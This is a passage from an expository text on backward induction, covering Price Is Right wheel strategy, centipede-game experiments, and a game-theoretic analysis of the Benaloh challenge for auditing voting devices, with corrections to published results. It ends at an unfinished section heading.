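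| First spin | First contestant stops | First contestant spins again | Second contestant, in the lead, stops | Second contestant, in the lead, spins again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 8.3% | 19.3% | 28.8% | 28.0% |
| 60 | 11.8% | 18.7% | 34.1% | 26.3% |
| 65 | 16.3% | 17.9% | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| 70 | 21.6% | 16.8% | 46.4% | 22.0% |

Without bonuses, then, the first contestant should stop at 70 or more and the second at 55 or more. Tenorio and Cason (2002) found the same thresholds in *To Spin or Not to Spin?* by having a computer go through all 64 million possible sequences of six spins. If the second contestant ties with the first, her threshold is 70. When all three play this way, the first contestant wins 30.8% of the time, the second 33.0% and the last 36.2%, so going last is a modest advantage.

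Since 2008, a score of 100 has paid $1,000 plus a bonus spin with a 10% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $25,000, for an average of $3,250. A second spin has a one-in-20 chance of producing exactly 100, so these prizes add $162.50 to the value of spinning. If the showcase is worth $30,000 and each finalist has an even chance of winning it, a place in the final is worth $15,000. The second contestant's advantage from stopping at 55 is then worth about $108, which is less than the $162.50, so she should spin again at 55. Her threshold rises to 60, while the first contestant's stays at 70.

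The limit of two spins gives this game its final nodes. Bayón, Fortuy Ayuso and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in the Showcase Showdown game with unlimited spins*, remove the limit and let each spin produce any number between 0 and 1, so no spin is certain to be a contestant's last. They show that the best plan is still to stop above some threshold. In their simplest example, a lone player receives her total, or nothing if it exceeds 1. With a total of x, spinning once more and then stopping is worth (1 − x²)/2 on average. This equals x at √2 − 1, or about 0.414, so she should stop once her total is above that. Looking one spin ahead is enough because a higher total makes stopping worth more and spinning again worth less, so if it is right to stop now, it will also be right to stop after any further spin.

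### What contestants do

Footage can test whether these strategies predict what contestants do, but it can't disprove that they are an equilibrium. In *High-stakes failures of backward induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2026) used a fan-edited episode guide to collect data on 10,071 showdowns from 5,235 episodes broadcast between 1979 and 2021. They left out decisions with an obvious answer, namely all of the last contestant's decisions and the second contestant's decisions when their first spin was below the score to beat. They called a decision difficult if the first spin was at most two steps below the threshold or one step above it.

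| | First contestant | Second contestant |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,071 | 4,488 |
| Departures from the solution | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| Difficult decisions | 2,069 | 790 |
| Departures in difficult decisions | 27.1% | 20.5% |
| Difficult decisions where spinning was right | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Difficult decisions where the contestant spun | 23.3% | 39.7% |

The low overall error rates are weak evidence for the theory, since hardly anyone needs backward induction to spin again after a 10 or to stop at 95. In the difficult cases, nearly all of the first contestants' mistakes were stopping at 60 or 65 when they should have spun again. Second contestants stopped too soon only slightly more often than they spun when they should have stopped.

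Some of these mistakes are expensive. With a $30,000 showcase and the current bonuses, a first contestant who stops at 65 gives up $393 in expected winnings, and one who stops at 60 gives up $1,189. A second contestant who spins at 60 while in the lead gives up $1,008. The second contestant's most common mistake, stopping at 55, costs only $55, so it is weak evidence of whether she can reason backward.

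### Why the first contestant stops too soon

Small misjudgements are one possible cause. Klein Teeselink and colleagues began with a model in which contestants misjudge the value of each option at random and expect others to do the same. The chance of spinning is

e^(λA) / (e^(λA) + e^(λB)),

where A is the value of spinning, B is the value of stopping and λ measures how strongly contestants respond to money. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach the best choice. With values in thousands of 2015 dollars, the authors estimated λ at 1.384. On that estimate, contestants pick an option that is better by $55 about 52% of the time and one that is better by $1,189 about 84% of the time. The model fits second contestants well, but first contestants spun in difficult cases 21.7 percentage points less often than it predicts.

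Tenorio and Cason had seen the same pattern in a much smaller sample, 282 showdowns from 1994 and 1995. First contestants with a 65 spun again in only 3 of 14 cases, and those with a 60 in 8 of 15. None of the 101 who had 70 or more spun again. Tenorio and Cason preferred to explain this by omission bias, a tendency to prefer a bad outcome from doing nothing over an equally bad one from acting. A contestant with this bias would rather stop and be beaten by a rival than spin again and go over 100.

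If so, second contestants should show it too, since they can also eliminate themselves. Tenorio and Cason could check this on only 18 second contestants, those with first spins of 50, 55 or 60. Klein Teeselink and colleagues had thousands of second contestants in their larger sample, so they could add a dislike of self-elimination to their model and fit it to both groups. They estimated the dislike as equivalent to losing $803. Adding it halved the unexplained gap for first contestants, to 10.4 percentage points, but the model now predicted that second contestants would spin 11.2 percentage points less often than they did.

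Their preferred explanation is limited foresight, which in this game means looking only one contestant ahead. A first contestant who forgets about the last contestant reasons like a second contestant in the lead, so she uses the wrong columns of the table above. With a 60, she thinks that stopping wins 34.1% of the time and spinning 26.3%. The correct figures are 11.8% and 18.7%. She therefore stops at 60 and 65, where the mistakes cluster. The second contestant has only one rival left to play, so looking one contestant ahead is enough.

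The authors estimated that 41% of decisions fit this shortened view of the game. Adding it to the model shrinks the unexplained gaps in difficult cases to 0.3 points for first contestants and 1.4 for second contestants. They observed only one decision per contestant, so they could not tell whether 41% of people always look one contestant ahead or everyone does so 41% of the time.

This fit is weaker evidence for limited foresight than it looks, because the new parameter directly changes only how first contestants see the game. It can therefore account for almost any cause of their stopping early without worsening the fit for second contestants. First contestants might, for example, underestimate how well rivals play or overestimate the chance of beating two rivals in a row. The authors name both biases as ones that would mainly affect first contestants, but did not model either. Omission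 bias may also play a small part. Adding it to limited foresight improved the fit when the authors assumed that contestants were highly averse to risk, or valued the showcase at half its retail price.

An experiment by Tenorio and Cason supports limited foresight, although they did not design it for that purpose. They had 69 people play the wheel game 30 times each on computers, for stakes 5,000 times smaller than on television. In one session they removed the first contestant, so the opening player had to look only one opponent ahead. The 18 people in that session wrongly stopped at 50 or 55 in 41 cases and wrongly spun at 60 in 34 cases. Omission bias predicts a strong lean towards stopping even in a two-player game. The wrong stops at 55 also hurt players less than the other mistakes, so random error alone would produce some lean towards stopping.

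Higher stakes did not make people play noticeably better. Error rates in the laboratory were close to those on the show, and the only clear difference was that television contestants did worse when they played first and held 65. Play seems to have improved more with time. Between the earliest and latest seasons in the large sample, first contestants' error rate fell from 8.2% to 5.1%, and the estimated share of short-sighted decisions fell from 65% to 18%. Second contestants' error rate stayed at about 4%. Most contestants play only once, so any learning must have come from watching others or reading about the game.

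### Centipede games played for money

In the wheel game, a contestant who wants to win has no reason to be generous. The centipede game is harder to interpret, because passing can come from kindness or trust as well as from a failure to reason backward.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published the first well-known laboratory study in 1992. Students played games of four or six moves against a series of different opponents. In most sessions the two piles started at 40 and 10 cents, and both doubled with every pass. The first player took the money at once in 37 of 662 games, and in 23 games both players passed every time. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain this by assuming that about one player in 20 is an altruist who always passes. Even a selfish player then has reason to pass early on, because the opponent might be an altruist or might think he is one.

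Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, found a very different result among highly ranked chess players, 69% of whom stopped at the first move. Every Grandmaster (the highest chess title) who moved first stopped immediately. In the laboratory part of the study, students and chess players played ten rounds each. Chess players facing each other quickly settled on stopping at once, while students facing each other did not. When students faced chess players, immediate stopping became ten times as common. Knowing that an opponent plays chess does not make a student better at backward induction, so much of that change probably came from what the students expected their opponents to do.

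Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, which appeared in a journal in 2011, repeated the chess-player experiment at two American tournaments and found almost the opposite. They paired 206 players anonymously, seated the two members of each pair in different rooms and had them play once for these amounts:

| Move | First player gets if play stops here | Second player gets if play stops here | Share who stopped on reaching this move |
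|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $1 | 3.9% |
| 2 | $2 | $8 | 10.2% |
| 3 | $16 | $4 | 19.3% |
| 4 | $8 | $32 | 35.2% |
| 5 | $64 | $16 | 58.7% |
| 6 | $32 | $128 | 63.2% |
| Nobody stops | $256 | $64 | |

None of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped at once, whereas all 26 in the earlier study did. First players who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken by stopping.

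The player with the last move does not have to predict what anyone else will do. A player who passes there receives $64 instead of $128, yet 7 of the 19 players who reached the last move passed. If they understood the rules, they cared about something besides their own money, such as rewarding an opponent who had been generous. Backward induction based only on the dollar amounts would mispredict such players even if they reasoned perfectly, so an experimenter who sees a pass cannot tell whether the player failed to reason backward or cared about something besides their own money.

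To separate the two, Levitt and colleagues had the same people play Race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10 while the other gets nothing. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent must leave it between 91 and 99. The same reasoning applies to 80, 70, and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. Generosity and guesses about the opponent do not affect the best strategy, unless a player would rather see the opponent win.

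In 57% of pairs, one player reached 10 and then made no mistakes. When players could add up to 10 instead of 9, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13% of pairs solved the game from the start. This version doesn't require longer or harder reasoning, but its pattern is much less obvious, so some of the success in the first version may have come from noticing round numbers.

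Skill in these races was almost unrelated to stopping in the centipede game. Fifteen people played both races perfectly, and they stopped on 5 of their 32 turns in the centipede game. The 87 who found no winning total in either race until the last possible step stopped at about the same rate, on 28 of 184 turns. Failure to reason backward is therefore a poor explanation for passing, at least among these players.

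The conflict between the two chess studies is harder to explain. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing on a draw or on how to split the prize money before a game. One Grandmaster said of his unseen opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him." But the players in the earlier study presumably knew the same customs. Playing the races first does not explain the difference either, because only 1.9% of the pairs who began with the centipede game stopped at move 1.

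Different expectations about opponents might explain why the two studies' results differ. With these payoffs, passing at move 1 risks $2 for a possible gain of $12, so it is worthwhile if the opponent's chance of passing too is above one in seven. In the later study that chance was about 90%. The Grandmasters in the earlier study would have been right to stop at once if they expected nearly all their opponents to take the money at move 2.

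## Auditing a voting device when the number of audits is limited

In the games so far, players took turns and saw each other's moves. When two players choose at the same moment, the basic form of backward induction fails because each player's best action depends on what the other does. One method of checking electronic votes has this structure in every round. Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague argued in 2016 that if the number of checks has a known limit, backward induction leaves the voter with no sensible way to play. Jamroga (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge*, replied that their argument is wrong and that backward induction fails one round before the end. He is right about their argument, but backward induction does solve the game if the analyst treats each round as a small simultaneous game with its own equilibrium.

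### Casting a vote or opening it

Some electronic voting systems use a device to encrypt each ballot and keep it secret. The voter cannot read the encrypted ballot, so she cannot tell whether the device encrypted her choice or a different one. Encrypting the ballot on her own equipment would expose her to pressure from anyone who wanted to buy or force her vote. If election officials supply the device instead, she needs a way to check it.

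In *Simple Verifiable Elections*, Benaloh (2006) proposed a simple audit, now called the Benaloh challenge. After the device produces an encrypted ballot, it displays the question "Do you wish to cast this vote?" If the voter answers yes, the device adds a digital signature that makes the ballot valid. If she answers no, it releases the data needed to open the encryption, and she can later use other software to check that the ballot contained what she had entered. She cannot cast a ballot that she has opened, because the opened version would prove to a vote buyer how she had voted. Instead, she makes a new ballot and gets the same question.

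The check works only if the device must commit to the encryption before the voter reveals whether she will open it. *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing* (Benaloh, 2007) describes a detailed version in which the device first prints the encrypted ballot, or a short code computed from it, where the voter cannot yet see it, and only then asks whether to cast. Hiding the printout also protects her from coercion. If she could read the code before deciding, someone could order her to cast the ballot when the code was odd and open it when it was even, then check whether she had obeyed.

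Benaloh relied on large numbers of ballots to expose a cheating device. If people open one ballot in 100 at random, a device that alters 300 ballots escapes detection with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Officials and observers can open ballots too, so most voters never need to. But Benaloh warned that a device can freely alter a ballot if it has information that nobody will open that ballot. A known limit on audits provides this information, because a voter who has used up her audits has to cast the next ballot.

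### The payoffs

Culnane and Teague modelled a single voter and a single corrupt device. In each round the voter casts or audits, and the device encrypts honestly or cheats. The device moves first, but the voter cannot see what it did, so game theorists treat the two choices as simultaneous. Both sides know what happened in earlier rounds. The game ends when the voter casts, or when she audits and finds that the device has cheated. If she audits an honest encryption, play goes on to the next round. In the last round she can only cast.

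A voter's plan therefore comes down to the round in which she will cast, n_cast, and a device's plan to the first round in which it will cheat, n_cheat. In Jamroga's notation, with c for the cost of one audit, the payoffs are:

| Case | What happens | Voter's payoff | Device's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| n_cast < n_cheat | The vote goes through as intended | Succ_V − (n_cast − 1)c | 0 |
| n_cast = n_cheat | The device changes the vote | −Fail_V − (n_cast − 1)c | Succ_D |
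| n_cast > n_cheat | The voter catches the device | −n_cheat × c | −Fail_D |

Succ is the reward for succeeding and Fail is the penalty for failing, with the subscripts V for the voter and D for the device. The model assumes that all five quantities are positive and that c is less than Fail_V, so one audit reduces the voter's payoff by less than losing her vote does.

The device's payoffs really belong to the attacker who rigged it. An attacker who wants to swing an election has probably rigged many devices, and one discovery could lead to an investigation of all of them. Jamroga therefore expects Fail_D to be much larger than Succ_D in practice. His running example is more modest, with Succ_D = 1, Fail_D = 4, Succ_V = 2, Fail_V = 3 and c = 1. With a limit of two rounds, which allows one audit, it gives this table (the voter's payoff is first):

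| | Device cheats in round 1 | Device waits and cheats in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter casts in round 1 | −3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Voter audits, then casts in round 2 | −1, −4 | −4, 1 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching. In the top-left cell, the voter would do better to audit. In the bottom left, the attacker would do better to wait. In the bottom right, the voter would do better to cast at once, and in the top right, the attacker would do better to cheat at once. Any equilibrium therefore requires at least one player to randomise. Culnane and Teague proved that the voter must do so in general, and Jamroga agrees.

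### Culnane and Teague's argument from the last round

According to their Lemma 2, if everybody knows the limit on audits, there is no Nash equilibrium in which the voter votes as intended. The argument has four steps.

1. In the last round the voter has to cast, so the device can cheat without risk, and it does.
2. The voter foresees this, so she casts in the second-to-last round at the latest.
3. The attacker foresees that, so the device can now cheat safely in the second-to-last round.
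4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 takes us back to round 1, where the voter casts and the device cheats.

Something must be wrong, because the supposed answer is not an equilibrium. A voter who knew that the device would cheat in round 1 would audit in round 1. Culnane and Teague's first lemma also rules the answer out, because a voter who always casts at once makes a fixed number of audits, zero. Together, the two lemmas would imply that the game has no equilibrium, which contradicts John Nash's 1950 proof that every game with finitely many players and plans has one if the players can randomise. Nash's theorem applies here because, with a limit of five rounds, the voter has five plans and the device has six, including the plan never to cheat.

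The mistake is easiest to find in the two-round game. Step 1 is correct. In step 2, the voter decides to cast in round 1 because auditing would lead to a round in which the device changes her vote, for a payoff of −4. This assumes that the device is honest in round 1, so that casting gives her 2. If the device cheats in round 1, casting gives her −3 and auditing gives her −1. She should therefore cast only if she thinks the device is likely enough to be honest, but in step 3 the device cheats for certain, which contradicts the assumption in step 2.

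The same is true in any round before the last and for any payoffs the model allows. If the device is sure to cheat in a given round, the voter loses Fail_V by casting and a smaller amount, c, by auditing.

Similar-looking reasoning was sound in the centipede game because nothing Ann did at move 3 could change Bob's best choice at move 4. Here, however, steps 2 and 3 concern two choices in the same round. The argument fixes the voter's choice first and then changes the device's choice in response, but it includes no check that the voter's choice is still best.

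A weaker version of the lemma still holds. No equilibrium of the limited game guarantees that the vote goes through as intended, because play always has some chance of reaching the last round, as shown below, and the device cheats in that round.

### Where Jamroga's procedure stops

Jamroga draws the game as a tree and works backward by deleting dominated choices, meaning choices that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. In the last round, being honest gives the attacker 0 and cheating gives 1, so he deletes "honest". In the two-round game, he then compares the options in round 1:

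| | If the voter casts | If the voter audits |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff from honesty | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker's payoff from cheating | 1 | −4 |

Neither row is better in both columns. The voter's options don't dominate each other either, since casting gives her 2 or −3 and auditing gives her −4 or −1. With nothing left to delete, backward induction stops here, as Jamroga (2024) concludes in *Pretty Good Strategies To Cast Your Vote Securely*, a set of slides from a talk. Jamroga works through a game with a limit of five rounds, and the deletions run out in round 4 in the same way.

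He then finds the equilibrium another way, by considering all the voter's plans together and looking for the probabilities that make the device's plans equally good. This is correct, but the difficulty he met is a limitation of deleting dominated choices. Most simultaneous games have no dominated choices and still have an equilibrium. Generalised backward induction uses that equilibrium, so it can continue when there are no dominated choices left to delete.

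### Replacing a subgame with its equilibrium payoffs

Kaminski (2019), in *Generalized Backward Induction*, calls the procedure a "folk algorithm" because game theorists had relied on it for half a century without a general proof. The analyst finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a subgame near the end of the tree, replaces that subgame with the equilibrium's expected payoffs, and repeats this on the shorter game that remains. The subgame may contain simultaneous moves, and its equilibrium may involve randomising.

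Backward induction needs a proof because subgame perfection is a condition on the subgames of the original game, and replacing one of them with a pair of numbers leaves a game that is not a subgame of the original. Kaminski calls this remaining game an "upgame". He proves that a set of strategies is subgame-perfect in the whole game exactly when the part inside the removed subgame is subgame-perfect there and the rest is subgame-perfect in the upgame. Applying this result repeatedly shows that backward induction finds all the subgame-perfect equilibria and nothing else. The result covers pure strategies and a broad class of behavioural strategies, including all behavioural strategies when the game is finite.

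The reason is similar to the one for the basic method. Suppose a player deviates both inside the subgame and before it, while the others keep to their strategies. Undoing her deviation inside the subgame cannot lower her payoff, because her original strategy was a best reply there. The remaining deviation is in the shorter game alone, and it cannot raise her payoff, because the strategies form an equilibrium of that game.

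Kaminski also corrects a well-known textbook in which Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole tell the reader to replace a subgame with the payoffs of one of its Nash equilibria. If the subgame contains further subgames, that equilibrium could include an empty threat, like the incumbent's plan to fight in the market-entry game, so it has to be subgame-perfect. When a subgame has several subgame-perfect equilibria, the analyst has to carry each one back separately, as with ties.

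Sometimes one solution settles many subgames at once. Kaminski's example is the harder version of the race to 100 from the previous section, where players may add up to 10 on each turn. In that game, 512 different sequences of moves bring the total to 10, and each leads to its own subgame. Solving them one at a time would be impractical, but the analyst can replace all subgames of the same type together.

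Backward induction requires subgames to replace. A subgame can begin only where every player knows what has happened so far, so a game with too much hidden information may have no subgame other than the whole game. In the voting game, a new subgame begins after every audit, because both sides have then seen that the device was honest. Neither side can see the other's choice in the current round.

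Researchers who study inspections have long solved games in this way. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends a model by Dresher in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are days. Take one inspection and two days, and suppose that the inspector gains 1 by catching a violation and loses 1 if one goes undetected. If he inspects on day one and finds nothing, the other side can safely break the rules on day two, so he loses 1. If he saves his inspection and nothing happens on day one, he will inspect on day two and nobody will dare to break the rules, so he gets 0. With day two settled, day one is a simultaneous game with these payoffs for the inspector, whose gains are the other side's losses:

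| | Other side obeys on day one | Other side violates on day one |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

In equilibrium, the inspector inspects on day one with probability 1/3, and the other side violates on day one with probability 1/3. The inspector's expected loss is then 1/3 whether or not he inspects on day one. No choice in this table is dominated. Von Stengel's method also solves games with any number of days and inspections.

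### Solving the voting game round by round

Now apply the same procedure to the voting game. Suppose we have already solved everything from the next round onward. Write w for the attacker's expected payoff there and v for the voter's, leaving out what she has already spent on audits. The current round is then this game:

| | Device is honest | Device cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Voter casts | Succ_V, 0 | −Fail_V, Succ_D |
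| Voter audits | v − c, w | −c, −Fail_D |

The voter prefers to cast if the device is honest and to audit if it cheats. The attacker prefers the device to cheat if she casts and to be honest if she audits. These preferences form a cycle, as in the two-round table above, so the round has exactly one equilibrium, in which both sides randomise.

The voter's probability of casting, p, must leave the attacker indifferent, since otherwise the device would not randomise. Honesty gives him w if she audits and nothing if she casts, so it is worth (1 − p)w. Cheating is worth p × Succ_D − (1 − p) × Fail_D. Setting these equal gives

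p = (Fail_D + w) / (Succ_D + Fail_D + w).

His expected payoff in the current round is then (1 − p)w, which serves as the new w for the round before.

With Succ_D = 1 and Fail_D = 4, the calculation starts from the last round, where the voter has to cast and the attacker gets 1. One round earlier, p = (4 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 5/6, and the attacker's payoff is 1/6 × 1 = 1/6. One round before that, p = (4 + 1/6)/(5 + 1/6) = 25/31, and his payoff is 6/31 × 1/6 = 1/31. Continuing in this way gives:

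| Limit on rounds | Probability that the voter casts in round 1 | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5/6 = 0.833 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 25/31 = 0.806 | 1/31 |
| 4 | 125/156 = 0.801 | 1/156 |
| 5 | 625/781 = 0.800 | 1/781 |

The table also gives the voter's whole strategy. With a limit of five rounds, she casts in round 1 with probability 625/781. If she audits instead, she has four rounds left and casts in the next one with probability 125/156, and so on until the last round, when she always casts.

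These numbers agree with Jamroga's Theorem 2, which he derived without backward induction. He sets R = Succ_D/(Succ_D + Fail_D), which is 1/5 here, and finds that a voter with N rounds left casts with probability

(1 − R) / (1 − R^N).

For N = 2 this is (4/5)/(24/25) = 5/6, and for N = 3 it is (4/5)/(124/125) = 25/31. The two methods agree for other payoffs too. The formula for w is equivalent to 1/w_new = 1/Succ_D + (1/R)(1/w), so the reciprocals of the attacker's payoffs are sums of powers of 1/R, divided by Succ_D. In the example they are 1, 1 + 5, 1 + 5 + 25 and so on. The voter audits with probability w_new/w, which equals (R − R^N)/(1 − R^N). Subtracting this from 1 gives Jamroga's expression.

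The voter could also use a mixed strategy, choosing at random before she starts the round in which she will cast her vote. With a limit of five rounds, she would choose rounds 1 to 5 with probabilities 625, 125, 25, 5 and 1 out of 781, each a fifth of the one before. Jamroga thinks deciding at random in each round whether to cast is easier to follow, because the probability of casting stays close to 0.8 until near the end.

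Backward induction shows that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. It is also the only Nash equilibrium. In any other, play would never reach some round, so it would always end before the limit. In the last round reached, either the voter would be certain to cast or the device would be certain to cheat. If she is certain to cast, the device will cheat, and she would gain by auditing. If the device is certain to cheat, she will audit, and the attacker would gain by having it stay honest. So in every Nash equilibrium, play can reach every round. Jamroga states this result as a lemma, but his printed proof has a slip. In it, the device cheats in a round where the voter is certain to audit, so the cheating is certain to fail.

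### What the voter gets

The device's probability of cheating, q, has to leave the voter indifferent in turn. Casting gives her (1 − q) × Succ_V − q × Fail_V. Auditing costs c either way and leads to the next round if the device is honest, so it gives her (1 − q)v − c. With Jamroga's numbers the condition is

2 − 5q = (1 − q)v − 1, so q = (3 − v)/(5 − v).

In the last round the device changes her vote for certain, so v = −3. One round earlier, q = 6/8 = 3/4 and her payoff is 2 − 5 × 3/4 = −1.75. Putting −1.75 back in as v gives q = 4.75/6.75 = 0.704 and a payoff of −1.52 for a limit of three rounds. The next two steps work the same way:

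| Limit on rounds | Probability that the device cheats in round 1 | Voter's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0.750 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 0.704 | −1.52 |
| 4 | 0.693 | −1.47 |
| 5 | 0.691 | −1.45 |

For the two-round game Jamroga prints −7/6, or about −1.17, and his slides repeat it. This is an arithmetic error. His own payoff table and probabilities give four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Voter's payoff | Contribution |
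|---|---|---|---|
| She casts in round 1 and the device cheats | 5/6 × 3/4 = 15/24 | −3 | −45/24 |
| She casts in round 1 and the device is honest | 5/6 × 1/4 = 5/24 | 2 | 10/24 |
| She audits in round 1 and catches the device | 1/6 × 3/4 = 3/24 | −1 | −3/24 |
| She audits an honest encryption, then the device cheats | 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24 | −4 | −4/24 |

The contributions add up to −42/24, which is −7/4. His figure of 1/6 for the attacker is correct.

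The error does not affect the point he draws from the number, which is that the equilibrium is bad for the voter. If staying at home is worth 0, she would do better not to vote. The table of outcomes makes this look worse still. The device changes her vote in 16 cases out of 24, and the vote goes through as intended in only 5. Jamroga's introduction promises equilibria of the limited game in which the voter casts her intended vote with high probability, but no two-round game has one. Solving for q with general payoffs gives

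q = (Succ_V + Fail_V + c) / (Succ_V + 2Fail_V),

which is always more than one half. The device therefore cheats in the first round more often than not, whatever the voter's payoffs are.

This formula contains none of the attacker's payoffs, so raising the penalty for a rigged device from 4 to 400 would not make the device cheat less often in equilibrium. The higher penalty would only allow the voter to audit less often, because a smaller risk of detection would be enough to keep the attacker indifferent. The voter's expected payoff would still be −1.75, while the attacker's would fall from 1/6 to 1/402.

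Rewarding the voter for catching the device would raise her payoff. In the model she gets no such reward, and her audits still count against her, though Jamroga mentions a reward for detection as a possible extension. Suppose that after catching the device she could cast her vote successfully by some other means, worth the usual 2. Catching it in round 1 would then give her 2 − 1 = 1 instead of −1. In the two-round game, she would be indifferent when 2 − 5q = −4(1 − q) + q, so q falls to 0.6 and her payoff rises to −1. That is still worse than staying at home, but the reward raises her payoff more than any number of extra rounds would.

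### Committing to an audit rate in advance

Jamroga responds to these poor payoffs by arguing that Nash equilibrium is the wrong standard for this game, because it treats both sides as equally able to predict each other. An attacker could use polls and machine learning to estimate how often voters audit, while a voter has no comparable way to learn about the device. He therefore prefers the Stackelberg model, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower learns it and picks a best reply. Here the voter is the leader and commits to a probability of casting, and the attacker responds.

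If the voter in the two-round game casts in round 1 with probability p, cheating at once gives the attacker p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4. Waiting until round 2 gives him 1 − p, since he succeeds whenever she audits in round 1. Waiting is better if p is below 5/6, and cheating at once is better if p is above it.

If the device waits, the voter gets 2 when she casts in round 1 and −4 when she audits, for an average of 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4. If it cheats at once, she gets −3 when she casts and −1 when she audits, for an average of −3p − (1 − p) = −1 − 2p.

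| Voter casts in round 1 with probability | Attacker's best reply | Voter's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Wait | −1 |
| 0.67 | Wait | about 0 |
| 0.80 | Wait | 0.80 |
| 0.83 | Wait | 0.98 |
| 5/6 | Either | between −2.67 and 1 |
| 0.90 | Cheat at once | −2.80 |
| 1.00 | Cheat at once | −3 |

The voter's payoff rises towards 1 as p approaches 5/6 from below, then drops sharply. At 5/6 the attacker is indifferent, and Jamroga assumes that the attacker then chooses the reply that is worst for her, so she has no best strategy. She can get within a small amount ε of 1 by casting with probability 5/6 − ε/6, but she could always do slightly better by moving closer to 5/6. The player in Osborne's example who can name any number below 1 has the same problem. Jamroga calls the upper limit of 1 the "Stackelberg value" and proves that this value exceeds the voter's payoff in Nash equilibrium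 in every two-round game of this kind.

The gain is surprisingly large given how little the voter changes her behaviour. She casts in round 1 with probability 5/6 in the Nash equilibrium and slightly less than that here. The attacker's payoff is also almost the same, at about 1/6. But the device is now honest in round 1 every time instead of a quarter of the time. When p is 5/6, the attacker is indifferent between cheating in round 1 and waiting, so lowering p very slightly is enough to make him wait.

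Rounding alone can have this effect. With a limit of five rounds, the equilibrium probabilities for the first four are 0.8003, 0.8013, 0.806 and 0.833, and Jamroga suggests that a voter could approximate them with "close to 0.8". Suppose she uses exactly 0.8. Cheating in any of those rounds then gives the attacker 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average, while waiting for the last round gives him a small positive amount, so a well-informed attacker waits. The voter's payoffs from casting in rounds 1 to 5 are then 2, 1, 0, −1 and −7, and her average is

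0.8 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.032 × 0 − 0.0064 × 1 − 0.0016 × 7 = 1.74.

Her equilibrium payoff was −1.45. This calculation is also evidence against Jamroga's advice that election authorities should allow only one audit per voter. The limit makes the strategy easier to follow, but a voter who can commit to a strategy gets at most 1 with one audit and can get 1.74 with four.

All of this depends on the commitment being binding. If the device will be honest in round 1, the voter prefers to cast her vote then with certainty, for a payoff of 2. But an attacker who expects this will make the device cheat. Player 1's promise to stay in the three-day relationship had the same problem.

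It is hard to see how a single voter could commit to a probability of auditing, since she votes once and nobody can infer a probability from one choice. An attacker can at best learn how often voters audit in general, and no individual has much influence on that rate, so each voter has reason to cast at once and leave the auditing to others. Commitment makes more sense for an organisation that carries out many checks and can announce a policy. Von Stengel discusses this case, which he calls "inspector leadership" and traces to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler. The inspector announces the same random schedule that he would have used in equilibrium, and the other side then obeys the rules for as long as the inspector has inspections left. In these models the indifferent party does what the leader wants, so the leader does have a best strategy. Under that rule, Jamroga's voter would also have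 a best strategy, at exactly 5/6.

The voter, as leader, also needs to know the attacker's payoffs, and Jamroga concedes that she may not. In general, the attacker waits only if the voter casts in round 1 with a probability below (Succ_D + Fail_D)/(2Succ_D + Fail_D). If Fail_D is actually 2, this threshold is 3/4. A voter who believes that Fail_D is 4 and casts with probability 0.8 would then get a payoff of −2.6 instead of 0.8. Casting with probability 0.7 would give her 0.2 in both cases. Because she loses much more by exceeding the threshold than by staying below it, a voter who is unsure of the attacker's payoffs should audit more often than Jamroga's best estimate suggests.

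Real voters seldom audit, which Jamroga finds encouraging because he advises casting immediately almost every time. But a voter who never audits gets −3, the worst payoff in the table above, so low audit rates are encouraging only if voters still audit often enough. In the two-round game, an audit rate of 1% deters cheating in the first round only if Fail_D is more than 98 times Succ_D. That ratio may be realistic at a polling station, where an attacker could lose hundreds of votes if one device is exposed. Culnane and Teague had in mind people voting from home, where a device may serve only one or two voters and the attacker has less to lose.

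Designers of voting systems have begun to cite the Stackelberg analysis. *Audit-or-Cast* (Rojjha, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the voter draws a random bit in each round to decide whether to audit or cast, and cites Jamroga's result that simple random auditing is close to optimal. A fair coin is far from optimal in his two-round example. It gives the voter −1, because half the time she audits an honest encryption and the device then changes her vote in round 2. But the *Audit-or-Cast* protocol does not limit the number of audits, so the attacker has no final round to wait for.

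## Auditing the same device with no limit on audits

The argument against limited audits started from the last round, where the voter has to cast and the device can cheat without risk. If she may audit as often as she likes, she faces the same choice again each time she audits an honest encryption, so there is no last round from which to start backward induction.

With Culnane and Teague's payoffs, the unlimited game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and in it the voter audits at the same rate in every round. This contradicts Culnane and Teague's own argument that the voter has no simple equilibrium strategy in this game. Jamroga rejected their argument about the limited game but accepted this one, and did so again in slides from 2024.

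The calculations below use the payoffs from the previous section. The attacker gains 1 by changing a vote and loses 4 if the voter catches the device. The voter gets 2 if her vote goes through and −3 if the device changes it, and each audit reduces her payoff by 1.

### What "no limit" can mean

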